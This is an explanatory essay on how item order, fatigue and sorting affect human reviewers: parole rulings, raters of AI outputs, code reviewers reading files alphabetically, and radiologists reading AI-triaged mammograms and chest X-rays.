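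The best-known study of judges is harder to interpret. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole, by eight judges in Israel. The share of favourable rulings started at about 65% after each food break and fell to nearly zero by the end of the session. Many people took this as evidence that tired or hungry judges refuse parole.

But the order of the cases was not random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) reported that prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to get parole, usually came last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation.

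Glöckner (2016) also used simulations to show that much of the decline could arise if judges avoided starting a long case just before a break. Favourable rulings took longer, so the cases such a judge heard at the end of a session would mostly end in refusal.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half of all prisoners deserve parole and the judge always decides correctly. Granting parole takes ten minutes, refusing it takes five, and each session lasts 30 minutes. The cases arrive in random order, and the judge can tell from the file how long each will take. If the next case won't fit before the break, the judge starts the next session with it.

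| Place in the session | Sessions that get this far | Parole granted |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 66% |
| 2nd | 100% | 50% |
| 3rd | 100% | 50% |
| 4th | 63% | 33% |
| 5th | 15% | 14% |
| 6th | 1% | 0% |

The approval rate falls from 66% to zero during each session and recovers after every break, even though the judge never gets tired. A session reaches a sixth case only if all six are refusals. The first case after a break is often an approval because only the longer cases are held over.

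This example shows that the pattern alone is weak evidence of fatigue, and that putting cases in random order is not enough if the cases themselves determine when a session ends. Fatigue may still have affected the real judges.

The same problem could arise when people review AI outputs. Suppose a reviewer works in one-hour sessions with breaks in between, and must write a short report on each harmful output. If they leave outputs that need a report until after the break when a session is nearly over, the last outputs they review in each session will mostly be harmless, and the reviewer will seem to have become more lenient. A manager can avoid this by fixing the list for each session in advance and having the reviewer finish it however long it takes.

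### Remedies for sequences

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker the items in a different random order. Carry-over then affects each worker's rating of an item differently and mostly cancels out in the average. Their figures suggest that the previous translation typically shifts a single rating by about 0.07 standard deviations. With 15 workers in separate orders, the average would be off by about 0.02. They did not test this remedy. A simple test would give half of the workers a shared order and the other half separate orders, then compare both sets of averages with expert ratings.

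Giving each rater a different order does less for other problems. If all raters flag fewer items as they tire, shuffling spreads the missed items evenly, but raters still miss them. Each rater also still forms a first impression of the AI system.

Repeating some items can reveal drift in a rater's judgments. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had two researchers mark uses of the phrase "rather than" as annoying or legitimate. Some of the uses came from papers written by GPT models. Each researcher saw the items in a different random order, and 40 early items appeared again later without being labelled as repeats.

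Forty repeats can detect only a large drift. If a rater changes one label in ten at random, the measured change in their flagging rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Detecting a change of 4.5 points, the larger of the two drops in the tweet study, would take about 200 repeats.

Raters might also remember their earlier answers. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, two annotators scored 250 texts again after four months. They recognised some of the texts but did not remember their scores. Their new scores correlated with their old ones at only 0.58 and 0.42, but most of these texts were chosen because annotators had disagreed about them, so the scores were probably less stable than usual.

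The case for breaks is weaker than the parole study made it seem. A better test would give raters breaks at random points and compare how many known problems they catch just before and just after each break. The second experiment by Pesenti and colleagues suggests that a pause can reset people's trust in a system, but participants waited only five seconds, so the news of an update probably mattered more than the pause.

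Calibration examples, which show raters the range of quality before they start, have some indirect support. Scholer and colleagues recommend showing documents of several relevance levels early on. In the translation scores, carry-over was weakest near the end of a batch, when workers had already seen a wide range of quality. Nourani and colleagues suggest introducing an AI system with examples of both its successes and its mistakes. None of these studies tested whether such examples improve later judgements.

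The evidence for feedback is stronger because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned who received it. Feedback made people much less likely to follow a chatbot that had been wrong, but more likely to follow one that had been right. A supervisor who gives feedback could therefore add known errors throughout the sequence, so that a long run of good outputs doesn't persuade reviewers to stop checking.

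## Reviewers reading a code change file by file

A code reviewer also works through a series of items, but the items are parts of one change, and the reviewer can move back and forth between them. On sites such as GitHub, a developer submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project's files, and other developers check it before accepting, or merging, it. AI coding agents now write entire pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, much the same as for code written by people.

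Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically by folder and name, so a file in a folder called "core" comes before one in "src", regardless of which matters more. A reviewer who starts at the top and gets tired will neglect the files that come late in the alphabet.

### Fewer comments further down the list

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, of which 26,685 had at least one review comment from a person. Files further down the list got fewer comments. This pattern remained after the researchers accounted for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting, and test files, which tend to come last alphabetically and get fewer comments. Their estimates imply that a file at the bottom of the list had about 29% lower odds of getting any comment than one at the top, or 20% lower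 when they analyzed only the first version of the code.

The Shape of Code blog post *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) reanalysed the data and found a steeper drop. It estimates that each successive file gets about 16% fewer comments, so the fifth file would get half as many as the first. The blogger calls this a rough guide, since the model explained only 36% of the variation.

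Neither analysis shows that reviewers miss more bugs in later files, which might simply have fewer problems to comment on.

### Two bugs in five files

Fregnan and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment in which 106 developers reviewed a change to five short Java files. The researchers hid one bug in the first file and another in the last, and randomized which bug came first. They swapped the two files by renaming them, so the list was alphabetical in both orders. Nobody told the developers that there were bugs to find.

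The corner-case bug was in code that calculates discounts. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code gave nothing to those at level 2. The other bug was a missing "break", the instruction that ends one branch of a Java switch. Without it, the program applied the British shipping rate and then doubled the cost.

| | Found in the first file | Found in the last file | Difference |
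|---|---|---|---|
| Corner-case bug | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 25 points |
| Missing-break bug | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 9 points |
| Both bugs together | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) | 17 points |

The effect was statistically significant for the corner-case bug but not for the missing break. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position matters more for bugs that take more effort to find. A reviewer has to compare the code with its documentation to notice the corner case, but can spot a missing break out of habit. One developer who found the missing break said they always check for it because they had made the same mistake before.

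This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. With groups of this size, a 9-point difference is compatible with both no effect and a 25-point effect. Also, the same developers saw the corner-case bug first and the missing break last. If that group had slightly better reviewers, the effect would look too large for the corner case and too small for the missing break. The two groups reported similar experience, but experience is only a rough guide to skill.

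The combined figure of 17 points avoids this problem, because every developer had one bug in the first file and one in the last. Fifty developers found exactly one of the two bugs, and 34 of them found the one in the first file. That split would be unlikely if position made no difference.

Shape of Code correctly objects that position explained almost none of the variation in who found the bugs. But a 17-point difference in a yes-or-no outcome accounts for only about 3% of the variation, and a team would still care about missing that many more bugs. By the same analysis, showing a file first helped as much as three extra years of Java experience.

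The first file was on screen for 8.58 minutes on average and the last for 6.09, which suggests developers paid less attention to the last file. But the gap may be partly because the first file is already on screen when the review opens.

When asked afterwards, most developers said that position hadn't affected them (72.6% for the corner-case bug and 76.4% for the missing break). Most of them may have been right, although Fregnan and colleagues see a mismatch between these answers and the results. A 25-point effect could arise if position changed the outcome for a quarter of the developers and made no difference to the rest. After one review in one order, the developers couldn't know which of them belonged to that quarter.

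### What "64% lower odds" means

Fregnan and colleagues report that developers had 64% lower odds of finding the corner-case bug when its file came last rather than first. When the bug was in the first file, 34 developers found it and 22 missed it (odds of 1.55). When it was in the last file, 18 found it and 32 missed it (odds of 0.56).

The probability of finding the bug fell from 61% to 36%, a relative drop of only 41%. Odds and probabilities change by nearly the same proportion when an event is rare, but not when it happens about half the time.

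Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) confuse the two in *Breaking the Alphabet*, a survey of developers. They write in one place that developers were 64% less likely to detect defects in the last file, and in another that developers were 64% more likely to detect bugs in the first file. The correct figures are 41% less likely and 69% more likely, and they apply only to the corner-case bug. For both bugs together, developers were 30% less likely to find a bug in the last file.

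### Looking for missed bugs in project histories

In *Does Order Matter?*, the same three researchers looked for this effect in real projects (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026). They examined 330,343 pull requests that each changed at least two files, drawn from 182 projects, to see whether files further down the list were more likely to need a bug fix later. The share of files needing a fix rose from 56.7% for those listed first to 61.5% for those listed 30th.

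These percentages are so high because of how the researchers identified bugs. For each file, they looked at the next pull request that changed it, and if its description contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error", they assumed the earlier reviewers had missed a bug. They left out files that nobody changed again, so 57% isn't the share of all reviewed files with a missed bug. Some of the fixes will also have dealt with older bugs or new requirements.

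The effect is tiny even on this measure. The correlation between a file's position and a later fix was 0.022, so position accounts for about 0.05% of the variation. The correlation is statistically significant only because there were 756,814 files.

Even this small effect may not come from position. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a 30th file, so comparing first files with 30th files partly compares very large pull requests with all the others. Bug fixes also varied with size. The rate was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% for those with ten, and above 59% for the largest. Comparing first and last files within pull requests of the same size would be a better test.

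Another problem is that a file's position can be related to its contents. California's lottery keeps a candidate's name from affecting their place on the ballot, but developers name folders after what they contain. Alphabetically, "config" and "docs" come before "src", so later files may be more likely to contain program code, where bugs occur. Rahman and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at program files, which makes this less of a concern. They also point out that the bias could go the other way if early files tend to be shared components that are especially prone to bugs. They did not account for how complex each file was or how often it changed.

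These results add little support to the experiment, but they don't contradict it, because a real 17-point difference could appear much smaller in such noisy data.

### Comments and bugs

*Does Order Matter?* also reports that each additional file in a pull request lowers a file's odds of getting any comment by about 8.7%. This figure describes the effect of the pull request's size, not the difference in odds between the first file and the second.

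It doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers get tired, either, because reviewers who write a similar number of comments on every pull request would produce much the same figure. Suppose a reviewer always comments on exactly two files. Each file then has a 20% chance of a comment in a pull request with ten files, and a 10% chance in one with 20. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.11, or about 7.8% per extra file. Many of the extra files may need no comment.

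The most surprising result is that files that later needed a fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment, after accounting for the size of the pull request. Rahman and colleagues reasonably conclude that visible review activity doesn't guarantee that reviewers catch bugs, but the result doesn't show that comments fail to help.

Reviewers probably comment most on complicated files, which also contain the most bugs. Suppose a project has 100 complicated files and 100 simple ones. Without comments, 60% of the complicated files and 20% of the simple ones would end up with a bug, and a comment cuts a file's risk by a third. Reviewers comment on 60 of the complicated files and 10 of the simple ones. About 36% of the files with comments then have a bug, compared with 32% of those without comments, even though every comment lowered its file's risk.

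A useful comment can also make a file look worse on this measure. If a reviewer points out a problem and the author agrees to fix it in a separate pull request, the file counts as having a missed bug.

### Do reviewers follow the list?

A file's position in the list should matter less if reviewers choose their own order. In *Breaking the Alphabet*, 42.4% of developers said they follow the alphabetical list, while others start with the most important files or group related ones.

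Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Not One to Rule Them All*, examined the order of reviewers' comments on 23,241 pull requests. In 44.6% of them, the reviewer went back up the list of files at least once to leave a comment. Some of these reviewers may still have read everything from top to bottom before commenting in a different order.

Reviewers seem to rely more on the default file order in longer reviews, when they are also most likely to be tired. Among reviews with comments out of alphabetical order, 77% of those covering three files began with a file other than the first one listed, close to the 80% expected if the order were random. For those covering ten files, the figure was only 49%, compared with about 90% expected from a random order.

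Reviewers who departed from alphabetical order commented on 42.1% of the files, compared with 39.0% for those who followed it. This is part of the reason Bouraffa and colleagues suggest that tools should support other orders. But a reviewer who comments on more files also has more opportunities to go back up the list, so being thorough may lead reviewers to depart from alphabetical order, rather than the reverse.

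### Putting the important files first

A simple alternative is to show the files with the most changed lines first. Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, tested this on past code reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a program for writing code. They treated files with comments as the ones that needed attention and checked how high each order would have placed them. Their main score is 1 if the first file with a comment is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on.

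The average score was 0.491 for random order, about 0.538 for alphabetical order and 0.560 for largest change first. Putting the largest change first improved only slightly on alphabetical order, except for files written in Kotlin, where the score rose from 0.448 to 0.538.

The comparison is biased in favour of alphabetical order, as Bagirov and colleagues acknowledge, because reviewers wrote their comments while looking at an alphabetical list. Larger changes may also get more comments because they have more lines to comment on. Nobody reviewed code in the new order, so the study can't show whether it would help reviewers find bugs.

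In *An Empirical Study on Code Review Activity Prediction*, Olewicki, Habchi and Adams (2024) asked 29 developers at a company to review changes to five files each, either in alphabetical order or with the riskiest files first. The researchers knew which files were risky because the company had already reviewed the changes, and those files had needed comments or corrections.

| | Alphabetical order | Riskiest files first |
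|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 28 | 27 |
| Comments | 65 | 77 |
| Comments that identified a known problem | 27 | 40 |
| Comments on the last two files | 25 | 9 |
| Risky files with a comment | 18 of 88 | 23 of 80 |
| Median time | 11.4 minutes | 11.4 minutes |

With the new order, developers wrote more comments and identified more known problems without taking longer. However, the share of risky files they commented on rose only from 20% to 29%, and with so few reviews, that increase could be due to chance. The new order also drew attention away from the last two files. That does little harm if those files really are safe, but a real tool would have to predict which files are risky and would sometimes be wrong.

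The position experiment gives a rough idea of how much the accuracy of a file-ordering tool matters. Suppose reviewers find 57% of bugs in the first of five files and 40% in the last, with a steady decline in between. If the bug is equally likely to be in any file, they find about 48% on average. A tool that always put the buggy file first would raise this to 57%, but one that put it first 60% of the time and last the other 40% would raise it to only 50%.

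Splitting up related files can also confuse reviewers. In three of the 27 reviews that showed the riskiest files first, a developer complained that a header file (which declares what the main code file contains) was missing, then found it further down.

Putting tests first may have fewer drawbacks. Bacchelli (2022), one of the researchers behind the position experiment, described another experiment in which developers saw either the tests or the main code first. They were equally likely to find bugs in the main code either way, but "250% more likely" to find a bug in the tests if they saw the tests first. If that figure refers to odds, the increase in probability was smaller.

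### What developers want

*Breaking the Alphabet* included 1,355 developers. Of those who answered a question about alphabetical file order, 10.2% called it optimal, 53.9% called it suboptimal, and the rest were neutral. Its defenders liked that it is predictable and makes files easy to find again.

Rahman and colleagues also report that 63.9% of respondents were concerned or unsure about whether file order makes them miss bugs. Most of this group answered "maybe" when asked if order had ever affected their ability to detect bugs, and only about 8% of all respondents said "yes". Developers with strong opinions about review tools may also have been more likely to take part.

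When developers were asked which order they would prefer, 489 responses favoured following the dependencies between files and 452 favoured grouping files by module. Only 20 mentioned sorting by the size of the change, the order tested on IntelliJ IDEA. Developers seem to want an order that helps them understand the change, which isn't necessarily the one that draws attention to the riskiest file. A tool could do both by keeping related files together and putting the riskiest group first, but none of these studies tested that.

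If two people review the same change, a tool could show one of them the list in reverse, which keeps neighbouring files together. If each reviewer independently finds a bug 57% of the time when its file comes first and 40% of the time when it comes last, at least one of them finds a bug in the last file 64% of the time when both see that file last. With opposite orders, this rises to 74%, but the chance of finding a bug in the first file falls from 81% to 74%. Reversing the list for one reviewer would therefore mainly help find bugs in the files that currently get the least attention, with little change in the total number found.

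### Showing which files people have read

Changing the order of files shifts attention from some files to others, but a tool could also show reviewers which files they have neglected. GitHub already lets people mark a file as viewed, though developers in the survey found such features limited. *Does Order Matter?* proposes showing which files a reviewer has opened, marked as reviewed or commented on, and warning the reviewer when the comments are concentrated in a few files.

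The researchers did not test these ideas. An indicator would probably help with files that a reviewer never opened, but it is less likely to reveal files that a reviewer only skimmed. In the position experiment, the last file was on screen for six minutes on average, and most developers still missed the bug in it. Reviewers might also click "viewed" just to clear the list. An experiment could hide bugs in randomly chosen files and switch on the indicator for half of the reviewers, to test whether they find more bugs or only mark more files as viewed.

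### When an AI agent wrote the code

None of the file-order experiments used code written by an AI system. Studies of AI-written pull requests have mostly measured how much review they get, and the results conflict. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. But the review rate seems to depend heavily on the project. In projects where the sample also included pull requests by people, a human took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones.

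The comments people wrote in those reviews did differ. About 26% of their comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with 1.6% on pull requests written by people.

Studies also disagree about how much discussion AI-written pull requests attract. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that they attracted less, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those written by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. More rounds could mean closer scrutiny or worse code. As *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points out, such studies reveal little about how individual reviewers judge AI-written changes.

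File order could matter more for AI-written code. A person who writes a change has normally thought about every file in it, so a bug in the last file has to get past both the author and the reviewer. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the first person to read it. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, only the developer who had asked for the code checked it, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no independent reviewer. If that developer skims the last file, nobody may have read it closely.

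The kind of bug may matter too. If AI-written code tends to look correct but not work as documented, its bugs will resemble the corner case more than the missing break. Repeating the position experiment with agent-written changes would test this, especially if some reviewers had requested the change and others were seeing it for the first time.

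## Breast-screening images sorted by an AI system

In breast screening, specialists look for signs of cancer in X-ray images called mammograms and recall some women for further tests. Fewer than 1 in 100 women screened turn out to have cancer. In England, Germany, Norway and Sweden, two people read each woman's images. An AI system can score the images beforehand, so a clinic could put the most suspicious ones at the top of the list or group the least suspicious together.

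A woman moved down a sorted list waits longer for her result, and the reader may be more tired by the time they reach her images. The women around her on the list are also less likely to have cancer, which may make the reader slower to suspect it in her.

### Two readers in opposite orders

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether tiredness affects screening results. At English screening centres, both readers normally go through a batch of about 35 women in the same order. If readers become less alert as they go, both will be least alert for the same women. At 46 centres, a computer randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order by both readers or in opposite orders. The trial lasted a year at each centre and involved 360 readers.

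| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers detected | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, and the results make a gain that large unlikely. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not have their images read as planned, and at 30 centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision. But detection was also nearly identical at the 16 centres where the second reader could not see that decision.

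However, this is weak evidence that readers stay alert, because opposite orders would help very little even if their attention faded. Suppose each reader catches 90% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 80% in the second, and the two readers miss cancers independently. If they use the same order, both miss 1% of the cancers in the first half and 4% in the second, or 2.5% overall. If they use opposite orders, both miss 2% in each half. Opposite orders would therefore catch about 27 more cancers in a trial of this size, where a difference of 100 could easily arise by chance. The gain is small for the same reason as with two code reviewers who read the files in opposite orders.

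### How readers change during a session

Following each reader through a batch is a better test. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that the first reader was almost as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th woman as in the first. But the share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for readers to tire. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same trial in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. They joined batches that a reader had worked through without a break of at least 20 minutes, which let them follow readers through the images of as many as 200 women. They also counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening to estimate how many the readers had missed.

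Sensitivity did not change significantly over these longer sessions. After adjustment for the women's age and screening history, the recall rate fell from 4.7% at the start to 4.0% by the 40th woman and 3.2% by the 200th. Readers also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55. Differences between the women are unlikely to explain these changes, because the pattern was the same whether readers worked through a batch forwards or backwards. The pattern also appeared in sessions of every length, so it did not arise simply because readers who were faster and recalled fewer women worked for longer.

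The evidence that detection held steady is not very firm. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five women, with a margin of error from a 0.6% fall to a 0.08% rise. Over 200 women, the odds would fall by about 8%, with a range from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway and found a significant decline in cancer detection over a session. The estimated number of cancers detected per 1,000 women fell from 4.0 at the tenth place in a session to 3.6 at the 200th. Sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 84.8%, while specificity rose from 94.8% to 96.2%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast this decline with their own result, but the two estimates are about the same size.

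The Norwegian decline might come from the order of the images rather than a change in how well radiologists read them. Radiologists detected 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in the first three positions of a session, compared with 3.8 after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues suspect that the radiologists' coworkers sometimes pointed out suspicious images so that someone would read them promptly, which amounts to manual triage. The main analysis excluded the first three positions. But if people also moved some obvious cancers into the fourth or tenth position, the cancers left for later would be rarer and harder to see, and detection would fall even if the radiologists read just as well throughout.

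In both countries, specificity rose as the session went on, which points to a stricter standard, not just fading attention. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that after viewing images from many healthy women, readers end their search sooner and become less willing to suspect cancer, much as people do in laboratory searches for rare targets. English readers start out recalling women so readily that when they become stricter, the first recalls they give up are mostly false alarms.

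Breaks partly reset readers' standard for recalling women. English readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a day and 4.7% after breaks of 20 minutes or more. Breaks may also be worthwhile for other reasons. In *Take a break*, a study of two-hour reading sessions, a break made readers less tired but did not significantly change their accuracy.

Some kinds of sorting might even help. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Radiologist Reading Performance by Ordering Screening Mammograms*, tested the idea that readers see abnormalities better when their eyes have adapted to a similar background. *Ordering mammograms for improved mammography screening performance* (2024) reports a specificity of 91.2% when the images ran from low to high breast density and 87.3% when they were in random order. With the sorted images, readers took 25 seconds per case instead of 29, and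 sensitivity was about the same. This experiment also took place outside a real screening programme.

### A list where half the women have cancer

If seeing many healthy women makes readers less willing to recall people, they may become more willing when cancer is common. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand examined this in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), using old mammograms from the Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. They chose 379 women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years of screening and 379 who stayed healthy.

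Two radiologists read each woman's images, and if either saw something suspicious, two radiologists discussed whether to recall her. They first did this without AI, then repeated it six weeks later with an AI system that scored each case and marked suspicious areas. The table compares their decisions with those from the hospital's original screening and with the AI system's own results.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
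|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Cancer-rich list, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Cancer-rich list, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common and became more willing to recall women. They expect the same at the top of an AI-sorted list, and the opposite at the bottom.

But a change in standard cannot easily explain all of the drop in specificity. Researchers often separate a reader's standard from their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue with the measure

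d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity),

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. If readers only become more willing to recall women, sensitivity rises, specificity falls and d′ stays the same. Here, d′ was about 2.4 in the original screening and 1.3 in the cancer-rich list. With the original d′, raising sensitivity to 81% would have lowered specificity only to about 94%, not 67%. The formula assumes that healthy and cancerous cases follow bell curves of equal width, so these numbers are rough, but the gap is large.

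The task was therefore probably harder because the study radiologists had less information. Unlike the original radiologists, they could not see a woman's biopsy history or any symptoms she had reported. They also had no earlier mammograms, which can show that a suspicious-looking spot has been there for years without changing.

The readers were also different people, so some of the difference may reflect skill or habit. There were only three of them, and two were authors of the paper, although according to the paper the readers were not told what share of the women had cancer. Because this was a laboratory study, recalling a healthy woman did her no harm, which may make a radiologist much more willing to flag a doubtful case.

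The share of cancers in the list was also extreme. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues acknowledge that even the high-risk part of a real sorted list would rarely be half cancers. A fairer test would give the same radiologists the same test cases and background information, and vary only how many of the surrounding cases are cancers.

The effect of the AI is also uncertain, because the session with AI always came second. In that session, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had caught before and caught 16 they had missed. Their sensitivity and specificity both moved towards the AI's, which fits the idea that they adopted its standard. But they had already practised on the same 758 cases and may have remembered some of them. Practice could also explain part of the fall in reading time, from 21 seconds to 13. Putting half of the cases through the AI session first could have separated these effects.

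### When radiologists can see the "normal" tag

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women who took part in real screening at 12 sites in Germany. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists read the women's images. For each woman, the radiologists could choose between their usual software and a viewer with AI support, and their behaviour complicated the analysis.

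The AI tagged about 57% of examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net", which gave a warning when a radiologist saw nothing suspicious in a case the AI rated highly suspicious. The original plan was to compare examinations that at least one radiologist had read in the AI viewer with those that both radiologists had read in other software.

The "normal" tag was visible in the worklist before a radiologist opened the images, and a separate tab showed only the tagged cases, one after another. Some radiologists read all the tagged cases in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest because it often had better zoom functions and because suspicious cases were easier to discuss when everyone had marked them in the same program.

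As a result, the AI group received too many easy cases, almost none of which involved cancer. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the AI tags 6,000 of 10,000 women's examinations as normal, and none of these women has cancer, while 60 of the other 4,000 do. Radiologists find every cancer with either viewer, but they use the AI viewer for 80% of the examinations tagged normal and only 40% of the others.

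| | AI viewer | Other software |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged as normal | 4,800 | 1,200 |
| Not tagged | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Cancers found | 24 | 36 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 3.75 | 10 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women after weighting | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The AI viewer appears to find far fewer cancers, although it has no effect on how many are found. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with overlap weighting. They estimated how likely radiologists were to use the AI viewer for each examination, based on who was reading it and whether it had the tag. They then weighted each examination by its estimated chance of being in the other group. In the example, a tagged case counts as 0.2 of a case in the AI group and 0.8 in the other, while an untagged case counts as 0.6 in the AI group and 0.4 in the other. After weighting, each group contains the equivalent of 960 tagged and 960 untagged cases, and the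 false difference disappears.

In the real data, before weighting, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. After weighting, the figures were 6.7 and 5.7, a relative increase of 17.6% with a margin of error from 5.7% to 30.8%. Radiologists recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early type, and some of these would never have become dangerous.

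The correction may be incomplete because the tag is only a yes-or-no summary of what the AI and the radiologists could see. Among the untagged cases, radiologists may have moved the most suspicious ones to their usual software, which would make the AI viewer look less helpful than it was. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method by analysing a pretend intervention that should have had no effect. They found a difference of 0.8%, but the margin of error ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could not rule out a moderate bias.

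The study does not show that sorting helps radiologists find cancer. Radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting a warning from the safety net, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. Those cancers alone could account for most of the gain of one cancer per 1,000. Results also vary between programmes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that recalls fell by 20% with AI in a Danish programme but rose by 13% in a Spanish one. It attributes such differences to the triage threshold and how clinics settle disagreements.

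### Are radiologists less careful with tagged cases?

A block of cases tagged as normal combines a low rate of cancer with an explicit message that nothing is wrong. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these cases and 30 seconds on cases with neither a tag nor a warning. They may have been less careful, or the images may have been easier.

In the German data, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 cases tagged normal, or about 1 in 7,700. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164 cases that the AI would also have tagged normal, or about 1 in 4,300. The comparison is rough, but the lower rate in the AI group is what one would expect if the tag made radiologists miss cancers.

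However, the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference, and radiologists had chosen which cases went into each group. They also sent about the same share of these cases for discussion with colleagues, 5.2% in the AI group and 5.1% in the control group. If the tag had made them much less willing to raise a concern, the AI group's share should have been lower. But for most of the AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer, so the other reader may have kept that share from falling.

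An experiment could separate the effects of the tag and the block by randomizing whether tagged cases appear together or among the others, and whether radiologists can see the tag. A low rate of cancer would affect the radiologists' readings only when the cases appear together, while a visible tag could affect them in either arrangement. Researchers would need to follow the women for several years to find out which cancers the radiologists had missed.

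Clinics could instead have radiologists skip the cases tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if no radiologist had read them, and the detection rate in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. Skipping these cases would remove more than half of the readings, but the women with those 20 cancers would have been given a normal result.

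### Who waits longer?

Sorting also changes when someone reads an image. This can matter more for chest X-rays than for routine breast screening, because a patient with a collapsed lung may need treatment within minutes. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated about a million chest X-rays, using the arrival and reporting times of a university hospital in Hamburg. The AI checked for eight findings and put the X-rays with the most urgent findings first. The table shows waiting times in minutes.

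| | First come, first served | AI order | AI order with a waiting cap | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, average | 80.1 | 35.6 | 38.5 | 30.3 |
| Collapsed lung, longest | 890 | 1,178 | 979 | 320 |
| Normal X-ray, average | 80.2 | 113.9 | 114.4 | 131.5 |
| Normal X-ray, longest | 940 | 2,093 | 1,412 | 2,087 |

Sorting did not make the simulated radiologist any faster, so patients with normal X-rays waited longer while urgent ones were read first. This is usually worthwhile, but it is dangerous for a patient whose urgent problem the AI misses. In this simulation, the AI missed 18% of collapsed lungs, and the longest wait for a patient with a collapsed lung rose from about 15 hours to nearly 20.

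The average wait for the missed patients was probably much less alarming, at about an hour compared with 80 minutes without sorting. This estimate assumes that the cases the AI correctly identified waited as long as they would with a perfect AI. Many of the simulated patients had several findings, so the AI could miss a collapsed lung but still move the X-ray up the list because of fluid around the lung. A missed patient with no other finding would join the normal cases at the end of the list. Only 31% of X-rays at this hospital were normal, so missed patients could wait longer at a clinic where most people have nothing else wrong.

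Making the AI more sensitive did not solve the problem. When Baltruschat and colleagues set it to miss only 5% of collapsed lungs, it raised false alarms for 20% of the patients without one. The average wait was about the same, at 36.7 minutes, and the longest wait rose to 1,293 minutes. But the longest wait is a poor measure for comparing settings, because it reflects only one of roughly 38,000 simulated patients with a collapsed lung. The share of these patients who waited more than an hour would be more useful.

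### Sorting in real hospitals

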